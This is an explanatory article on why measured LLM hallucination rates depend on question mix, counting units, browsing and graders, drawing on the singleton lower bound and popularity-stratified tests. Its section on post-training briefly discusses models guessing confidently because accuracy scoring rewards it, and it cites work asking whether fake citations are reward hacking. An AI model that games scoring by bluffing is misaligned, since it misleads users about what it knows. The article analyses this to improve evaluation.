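# How the Choice of Questions Determines a Measured Hallucination Rate

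## What a hallucination rate measures and why the questions matter

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Some of what they produce is false but reads just like the rest, such as a wrong birth date, a court case that never happened, or a software command that does not exist. Researchers call this a *hallucination*, meaning a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all of them wrong.

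A model can also decline to answer or reply that it does not know. That is *abstention*, which does not count as hallucination here. The field uses the word "hallucination" more loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% of them defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

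A *hallucination rate* is the share of answers, claims or questions in a test that contain a hallucination, so one model can have many such rates.

### Two figures for one model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, a document that reports a developer's tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives very different error rates on two sets of prompts for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. A *prompt* is the text that a model responds to, including any earlier turns of the conversation. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of the model's factual claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. On SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions, the model answered 40% of the questions wrongly without the web.

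Both figures can be right. Between the two tests, OpenAI changed the prompts, web access, what it counted, and the *grader*, which is the person or model that decides whether an answer contains a hallucination.

### How the mix of questions sets the rate

A *prompt distribution* is the population of prompts that a test samples, with the probability of drawing each one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build it into their definition of a model's error rate. They write μ(c) for the probability of drawing prompt c, and p̂(r | c) for the probability that the model gives response r to that prompt. The error rate is then

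err = Σ μ(c) p̂(r | c)

where the sum runs over every pair of a prompt and a false response to it. The prompt probabilities appear in every term, so nobody can compute the rate without first settling on them.

Sorting the prompts into kinds makes the sum easier to handle. Let w_k be the share of prompts of kind k, and r_k the model's hallucination rate on that kind. For a prompt distribution D,

R(D) = Σ w_k r_k

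Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of everyday questions and 42% of questions about obscure subjects. A tester who draws 95 everyday questions and 5 obscure ones should expect 1.9 + 2.1 = 4 wrong answers in 100. A tester who draws 5 everyday questions and 95 obscure ones should expect 0.1 + 39.9 = 40, a rate ten times higher for the same model.

Other mixes give rates between 2% and 42%. Moving one percentage point of the mix from everyday to obscure questions adds 0.4 percentage points to the rate, which is a tenth of the first tester's rate. A small error in estimating what people ask can therefore noticeably distort the estimate of how often they get a false answer.

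In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of its set of difficult factual questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy to tell models apart, and most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

A table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison, because the grading method, the unit of counting and the lack of web access stay the same while the prompts change. Two of the prompt sets come from LongFact, for which a language model wrote questions that call for detailed answers. One set covers broad concepts, and the other covers specific objects such as people and places. The third prompt set, FActScore, consists of requests for biographies of notable people. The table shows the percentage of claims that were false.

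| Model | Broad concepts | Specific objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 23.5 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 8.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

GPT-5's hallucination rate is nearly three times as high on biographies as on concepts, and o4-mini's is thirteen times as high. The ranking also changes. o4-mini has a lower rate than o3 on concepts but a much higher one on biographies. GPT-4.1's rate is slightly lower than GPT-5's on the first two sets, by margins small enough to be noise, and much higher on the third. Because each model has its own r_k for each kind of prompt, the share of each kind in the test can determine which model has the lowest overall rate.

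The framing and wording of a question can matter as well as its subject. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether 17 models invent things when they handle requests about code, and the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variance in results. Hallucination rates differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34) between requests framed in terms of documentation and requests put as questions. Kim and colleagues put factual questions to models in 30 different wordings and found that some wrong answers became right under a rewording that added no information.

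### Claims, responses and questions

A hallucination rate also depends on whether the evaluator divides by claims or by responses. To count claims, a grader first splits each response into separate statements. In OpenAI's grader instructions for the LongFact and FActScore prompts, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. If only the dates were wrong, one of the six claims would be false, while a count by responses would record the whole answer as one that contains an error.

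OpenAI's ChatGPT figures show how much counting by claims and counting by responses can differ. The average gpt-5-thinking response had 7.2 correct claims, so an error rate of 4.5% implies roughly one false claim for every three responses. If those errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The reported 4.8% is much lower, partly because it covers only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in a few responses. The choice also affects how much a model appears to have improved. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, when counted by claims, and 78% lower when counted by responses.

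Tests with short answers usually count *questions*. Abstentions then affect the rate, because an evaluator can divide the wrong answers by all the questions or only by those the model attempted. The "hallucination rate" for SimpleQA in the system card is a share of all questions. In a later breakdown of two models, OpenAI lists right answers, wrong answers and abstentions that add up to 100%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts about people, places and other entities, excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates.

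A fourth denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained from. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Artificial Analysis's test, defines the hallucination rate as i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers and a the number of abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well medical assistants remember earlier conversations, defines the rate in much the same way.

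The system card's SimpleQA results include enough data to calculate a hallucination rate for each of the three ways of counting questions. The figures are percentages, and the last three columns differ only in what the wrong answers are divided by.

| Model | Right | Abstained | All questions | Attempted questions | Questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 5 | 40 | 42 | 89 |
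| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 52 | 26 | 54 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 1 | 75 | 76 | 99 |

The small GPT-5 model scores better than the large one in two of these columns and worse in the third. It has far less factual knowledge, but it abstains on half the questions.

Dividing wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to get right measures how often it guesses when it can't answer correctly, but is a poor guide to how many false answers a person will see. A model that gets 90 questions in 100 right, gets 9 wrong and abstains on 1 has a rate of 90%. A model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 abstentions has a rate of only 50%, yet it gives more than four times as many false answers. Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, so the 81% applies only to the other 61%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly,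 not the four in five that a reader could easily take the 81% to mean.

Newer models guess far less. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis listed hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the revised test. Carbon's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 54. That score and the 11% rate imply that Carbon answered about 5% of all questions wrong, on a test from which the firm had removed the easy ones.

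### Browsing, grading and the rest of the gap

The GPT-5 system card does not separate the effect of the questions from the effects of browsing, the denominator and the grader, so it cannot show how much of the difference between 4.5% and 40% comes from the questions. A clean answer would need two more measurements for gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA with browsing and ChatGPT conversations without it. OpenAI published neither.

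On the LongFact and FActScore prompts, OpenAI found that between 1.1% and 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false. On SimpleQA, the model answered 40% of questions incorrectly. Browsing was off in all of these tests, so it cannot explain the difference, and abstention hardly affects it because the model attempted 95% of the SimpleQA questions. Most of the difference probably comes from what the prompts ask for. SimpleQA was designed to contain questions that models get wrong. Counting claims instead of questions also contributes. A model writing a biography can choose some of the facts it includes, so easy claims dilute the hard ones, while a SimpleQA question asks for a single hard fact that the model must either state or decline to give.

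Browsing could still explain much of the original gap. When OpenAI turned it on, the share of false claims fell from 3.7% to 1.0% in gpt-5-thinking's biographies and from 1.1% to 0.7% on broad concepts. Short factual questions are the kind a web search can settle, so the 40% might have been much lower with browsing.

The grader's contribution is harder to estimate. For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for both major and minor errors. Human checkers agreed with this grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans. That is somewhat reassuring, but disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, and OpenAI did not publish how many of the disputed claims were false alarms. SimpleQA is easier to grade because each question has one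 short reference answer.

The card also reports that, with browsing on, a higher share of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false on the ChatGPT prompts (4.5%) than on any of the three public sets (1.0% at most), contrary to the usual expectation that tests are harsher than ordinary use. Differences in grading may explain some of this, but people's own prompts are not always easier than test questions.

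### Natural, selected and constructed prompts

Evaluators use three kinds of prompts. *Natural prompts* are ones people wrote for their own purposes, sampled without regard to whether models fail on them. *Selected prompts* are ones a tester kept because some model failed on them or because the tester expected a failure. *Constructed prompts* are ones someone wrote or generated for a test, such as questions about a person who does not exist.

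OpenAI's ChatGPT prompts are meant to represent natural prompts, though outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how well they do. Many tests use prompts that are both constructed and selected. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues had a software agent write questions from authoritative publications, then ran the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

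Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, make similar distinctions among benchmarks for hallucination detectors, tools that flag false statements in a model's output. They sort the benchmarks by how the errors arose. In *natural* benchmarks, models make errors while doing an intended task, and annotators find them afterwards. *Semi-natural* benchmarks also contain genuine errors, but their makers choose or alter the conditions to make errors more likely. HaluEval-Wild, for example, uses real user queries picked because they were likely to cause errors. In *synthetic* benchmarks, the makers create the errors or the misleading evidence themselves, for instance by altering a true text.

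These classes fit the three sources of prompts only loosely. For example, a question about a nonexistent person is a constructed prompt, but any false answer is the model's own, so the result is closer to semi-natural than to synthetic. Belikova and Rykov's warning about their classes also applies to prompts. Natural data are closest to real use, but their errors are hard to control and vary between settings. Semi-natural data overrepresent the failures that the setup provokes, so they are not an unbiased sample.

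This matters because people often confuse two quantities. The *typical-user rate* is R(D) when D is the distribution of prompts that users actually send. The *elicited worst-case rate* is the rate that testers find when they choose or search for prompts in order to produce hallucinations. In the earlier example, the typical-user rate might be 4%. A tester trying to elicit hallucinations would drop the everyday questions and report 42%, and with more effort could select only the obscure questions that the model always gets wrong and report 100%. A worst-case rate therefore depends partly on how hard the tester searched, and converting it to a typical-user rate requires the shares w_k. The typical-user rate is an average, so it can hide differences between users. A person whose work consists of obscure questions would encounter a rate close to 42% every day.

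Prompts taken from real use may or may not represent typical use. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which test for disallowed content rather than hallucination, contain conversations representative of challenging examples from its products. The company built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and cautions that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

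## Theory: why rarely stated facts attract false answers

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining alone leads to false statements about some kinds of fact, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument also helps explain why r_k, the hallucination rate on questions of kind k, differs so much between kinds.

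### Facts without a pattern

The argument concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts. Knowing a million people's birthdays does not help a model work out the next person's. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rule and correctly judge that 572 < 120523 even if that inequality was not in its training data, so there is no statistical reason for it to fail. OpenAI compares the two cases to sorting pet photos. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples would let it work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

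If an arbitrary fact never appeared in a model's training text, the model can only guess or abstain. The number of such facts depends on how much the training text omits.

### Estimating what the training text left out

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement from a source will be about something not yet in the sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of *singletons*, items that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

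This works because a statement's subject is missing from the rest of the sample only if it is a singleton, meaning it appears just once. The share of singletons is therefore the share of statements whose subject would be new to someone who had read all the others, which makes it a good estimate of the chance that the next statement's subject will be new too. The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

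Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million cover 800,000 well-known people, with 100 statements each. The other 20 million are each about a different person who appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. These singletons make up 20% of the statements, so about one in five further statements would give the birthday of someone new to the model. Singletons are a much larger share of the people in the text, at 96%.

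A model with perfect memory could correctly give the birthdays of all 20 million singletons. The proof uses their number only to estimate how much is missing from the text, and the unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays the text never gave. Real models can also fail to retain a fact that appeared once, which adds errors that the proof doesn't count.

### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala's 2023 result covers text that a model generates without a prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they and two colleagues at OpenAI extended it to prompts and abstentions. In their setting, every prompt has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and independently of all other prompts. Each training example pairs a prompt with either the correct answer or "I don't know". Then, for any training method, the following holds with a probability of at least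 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the base model's error rate on prompts from the distribution μ, which also supplied the training prompts.
- sr is the *singleton rate*, the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- N is the number of training examples.
- |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, which is 364 for a birthday. The formula uses the prompt with the fewest.
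- δ is the model's *miscalibration*.

δ measures a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the usual, stronger sense if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. δ considers together all the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/min|E_c|, which for birthdays is about the chance that a blind guess is right. It is the difference between how often these answers occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling all those probabilities up or down together.

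In the birthday example the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a base model with negligible δ must get at least 18% of birthday prompts wrong. OpenAI's paper drops the small terms and gives 20%. With one million statements instead of 100 million, and the same singleton rate, those terms are large enough to bring the guaranteed minimum under 8%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate of about the singleton rate, here 20.1% at most, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

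Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied how often records repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate increased almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate below the singleton share doesn't contradict the bound. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and hallucination fell by up to 40%. More singletons went with more hallucination in both these models and fine-tuned language models, but the coefficients varied so much that they relied only on the direction of the effect.

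### From writing answers to judging them

The 2025 proof works by comparing two tasks, writing an answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. For the judging task, half the examples are valid responses from the training distribution and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/min|E_c|, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of examples it misjudges (IIV stands for "is it valid"), then

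err ≥ 2 err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

where |V_c| is the number of valid responses to prompt c, including "I don't know".

The judge can make two kinds of error. It may accept a wrong answer because the model gives that answer a high probability, in which case the model will often produce it. It may also reject a right answer because the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model must then give the remaining probability to other answers, most of which are wrong.

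Birthdays show where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model never abstains and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates for anyone whose birthday was not in its training data, each date gets a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Valid examples are half of all examples, so if such people account for 20% of the valid ones, the judge misjudges 10% of the total, and doubling that gives 20% again.

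This comparison covers errors unrelated to rare facts. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Language models process text in chunks longer than a letter, so counting letters is hard for them however much text they were trained on.

Book and article references fit this explanation less well. Publications tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in other papers, so few should be singletons, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only a minimum hallucination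 rate, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate.

### Why models keep guessing after post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays, but the 2025 and 2026 papers argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of success, scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

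"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how the test will score it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a guess has probability q of being right, it earns q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

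Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Scoring rule in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers count | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
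| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini | Only right answers count | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises from 21% to 77% on the same questions.

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers differed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change.

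These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing and that models respond to instructions about scoring, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of accuracy scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and incentives as causes without separating them empirically. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, treats it as a hypothesis that rewards favour answering and calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards.

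Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but raises a more practical objection, that confidence thresholds would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. The version published by Stuff adds that checking confidence takes extra computing and that consumer businesses have reasons to prefer quick, confident answers. If so, better benchmarks might not be enough. But Kalai and colleagues' proposal is about tests, and it would allow test instructions to call for best guesses where those are useful. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

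### How far the argument reaches

The singleton bound assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts. The 2025 OpenAI paper calls this assumption unrealistic and says error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. That is plausible for a test of obscure facts, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and the error rate would probably be lower on a test about country capitals.

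Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theory assumes. The 2023 proof requires that no unseen statement be much more likely to be true than the others. That assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, and a model could learn the habit. Kalai and Vempala say that such regularities, or documents that contain several facts, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

The bound is most informative for base models. It formally covers any model trained on the N examples, but a large δ can make it uninformative. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its δ is close to 1 (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture by Kalai). Post-training can raise δ in real models. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A chatbot that has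 learned to abstain can therefore hallucinate at a rate below the singleton rate.

*Innovation* (2026) proves a related bound based on how often a model makes new statements, meaning ones absent from its training data. The bound doesn't involve calibration. If only a tiny fraction of the possible new statements are true, and nothing indicates which ones, then almost all of the model's new statements will be false. Under those assumptions, a post-trained model has to stop making new statements to avoid hallucinating.

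Some researchers make the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The 2025 paper gives a counterexample, a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator that could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The two sides define hallucination differently, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. Their result also has little bearing on measured rates, because the input a model fails on could be one that nobody ever sends.

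The singleton bound does not apply to a model with web search, because the proof assumes that all of a model's information comes from its training examples. With search, a model can look up a birthday that its training text never gave. The argument about scoring still applies when the search finds nothing, since guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining.

### The share of singleton-like questions in a test

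Kalai and Vempala also prove a version with a separate minimum hallucination rate for each type of fact, based on that type's singleton rate. The minimum for a mixed test is the average of these, weighted by each type's share of the questions, w_k. If the singleton rate is 0% for country capitals and 20% for birthdays, a calibrated base model's minimum rises from about 1% when birthdays make up 5% of the questions to about 19% when they make up 95%.

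The choice of questions within a type matters just as much. The 20% for birthdays applies only if the test draws people in proportion to how often the training text gives their birthdays. A tester who asked only about the 800,000 well-known people might find no errors. If the tester asked only about people whose birthdays never appeared in the text, a model that always guessed would be wrong 364 times in 365.

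*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple statistics of the training data could be enough to estimate the hallucination rate of a well-calibrated model. Few outsiders can compute these statistics, because most developers of leading models keep their training data private. Testers instead use stand-ins for how often a fact appears in the data, such as the popularity of its subject.

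## Tests that compare popular and obscure subjects

A *long-tail topic* is a subject that few texts discuss and few people ask about. If the theory is right, models should learn less about such topics and, unless they abstain, make more errors. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by sorting questions according to how well known their subjects are.

### Early experiments

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from two existing sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They worked mainly with models whose training text is public, so they could count the training documents that covered each fact. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant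 documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Models did worst on questions about rare facts, but people who could read the relevant background text did best on them, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the training text causes the difference. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

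*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for document counts. It tested ten models on PopQA, a new set of 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns) answered 16% of those 4,000 correctly, so GPT-3's extra size had helped mostly with popular subjects.

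Neither experiment separated wrong answers from abstentions. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) did so in *Head-to-Tail*, where they tested 16 models on 18,171 questions and told them to answer "unsure" when not confident. They ranked subjects by traffic, such as votes on the film site IMDb, or, where they had no traffic data, by the number of recorded facts or works. The *head* consists of the most popular subjects, which together account for a third of all popularity. The *torso* accounts for the next third and the *tail* for the rest. More than 99.9% of IMDb's titles are in the tail.

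The table shows percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which divides wrong answers by attempted questions.

| Model | Group | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40 | 23 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33 | 20 | 47 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19 | 16 | 65 | 46 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16 | 30 | 54 | 65 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13 | 33 | 54 | 71 |
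| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6 | 39 | 55 | 86 |

GPT-4 gave fewer false answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones because it abstained much more often on the obscure ones. Llama 2 abstained at about the same rate regardless of popularity, so it gave more false answers as subjects became more obscure.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested longer answers in *FActScore* by asking three systems for biographies of 183 people. They sorted the people into five rarity groups by mentions in Wikipedia or page views, whichever was higher, from below 100 in the rarest group to 100,000 or more in the most frequent. Human checkers then compared each claim with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people and 16% of its claims about the rarest, leaving out biographies ChatGPT declined to write. Gaps in Wikipedia explain only a little of this difference,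 since the researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare people and found that 3 were true.

### Results for newer models

Since then, leading models have come to have difficulty mainly with even rarer subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models, some from mid-2026, on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The leading models now score about the same on the two easiest tiers. On the sixth tier, GPT-5 answered 44% correctly and the later GPT-5.5 answered 67%. On the seventh, which includes questions about little-cited computer scientists, the best models answered 22–28% correctly.

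Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, so the sorting itself produces some of the decline between tiers. It does not explain GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5 on the same tier. Much of the progress seems to come from larger models, since Li found that among 100 models with published sizes, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

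How models respond to questions they can't answer correctly has also changed. Li looked at the questions in the three hardest tiers that each model failed to answer correctly. GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 98% of these, Claude models to 11% on average, and the smallest GPT-5 models to 3–4%. The models abstained on the rest. When a model abstains as reliably as the smallest GPT-5 models, obscure questions lower its accuracy but add few hallucinations.

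Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, investigated why models still struggle with obscure facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared those from the least-viewed fifth of pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. They first gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, to see whether it could supply the fact. Gemini 3 Pro could do this for 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. They then asked four questions about each fact without the passage, and counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly. Of the facts it had been able to supply, Gemini knew 63% of the obscure ones and 85% of the popular ones. When it could reason before answering, these figures rose to 83% and 96%. The model had stored most of the obscure facts but had trouble retrieving them. All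 the facts tested appear in Wikipedia, so the result may not extend to much rarer ones.

The gap also appears in long answers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided the subjects by page views into head (most viewed), torso and tail (least viewed). The subject's own Wikipedia page supported 74–88% of GPT-5's claims about head subjects and 50–63% of its claims about tail subjects.

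The size of that gap depends heavily on the grader. When Braslavski and colleagues also gave it pages from a Wikipedia search, the difference between head and tail shrank from 24 to 13 percentage points for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. The extra pages let the grader confirm more claims about obscure rivers, but they also lowered the scores for popular subjects. Since more evidence can't make a supported claim unsupported, the grader, a small language model, was probably missing relevant passages. The researchers avoided this problem with a simpler check, comparing the river lengths in GPT-5's answers with a database. The typical error was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though the popular rivers are generally longer.

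Some models are about as accurate on obscure subjects as on popular ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by their number of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured the share of each model's statements that were correct. For DeepSeek V3.2, this share rose from 37% for the least documented subjects to 48% for the most documented. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed between 43% and 46%.

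One kind of error is more common for popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided false answers into those that draw on something the model has learned about the subject and those that don't. In LLaMA-3-8B, an older small model, false answers that didn't draw on such learning fell from 94% of answers about the least-viewed subjects to 34% for the most-viewed, while those that did rose from 1% to 14%.

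### What search changes

Kandpal and colleagues found that models given a paragraph containing the answer were most accurate on the rarest questions. The difficulty is finding that paragraph. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that some widely used search methods work well mainly on common subjects that appeared in their own training data. Mallen and colleagues found that search helped most with obscure subjects but sometimes made answers about popular ones worse, because it returned misleading text.

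*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images by searching a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy was 74% for subjects with over 10,000 page views a month and 41% for those with under 100. Of 1,200 sampled failures, 26% concerned subjects missing from the collection. A chatbot that searches the live web would have more sources to search. Yet PerplexityAI, the one web-search product in Min and colleagues' 2023 test, scored only half as high on the rarest people as on the best-known. None of these researchers tested a current chatbot with web search at each level of popularity, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

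### One academic's biography

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested models on a subject he could check with certainty, his own biography. He gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements himself. The text gives the number of models as 29, but the results table lists 33.

Thirteen of the 33 models made no errors, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four. The false statements included wrong years for Monperrus's doctorate, research groups that don't exist and awards Monperrus never won.

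A single case like this can show that a model invents facts about a real person, and what sort of facts it invents. The tester can also catch errors that no reference work would expose. But one case cannot establish a hallucination rate for obscure people. Each model wrote one biography, and the longest was eight times the length of the shortest, so a raw count of errors favours brief answers. A model could also avoid errors by luck. If 3% of its claims about such people were false, a biography containing 30 independent claims would still have a 40% chance of being error-free.

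Monperrus argues that the test is representative of queries about average people. But most people have not published research papers and software, so a model has much less text to learn from about them. The test also doesn't include a famous person for comparison, so it can't show how much obscurity contributed to the errors.

### How measures of popularity disagree

Page views measure how often people read about a subject, link counts how often editors link to it, document counts how much of the training text covers it, and search volume how often people look for it. These measures can differ widely for the same subject. The Xiaomi SU7, a car that went on sale in 2024, is among the most popular subjects in Braslavski and colleagues' set because they used page views from that year. Training text that ended in 2023 would contain almost nothing about it. A company's login page can attract a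 huge number of searches even if hardly anyone has written about it.

Braslavski and colleagues found that, for disasters, the correlation between page views and incoming links on English Wikipedia was 0.68 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16, so a disaster that is obscure to English readers may be well known in China.

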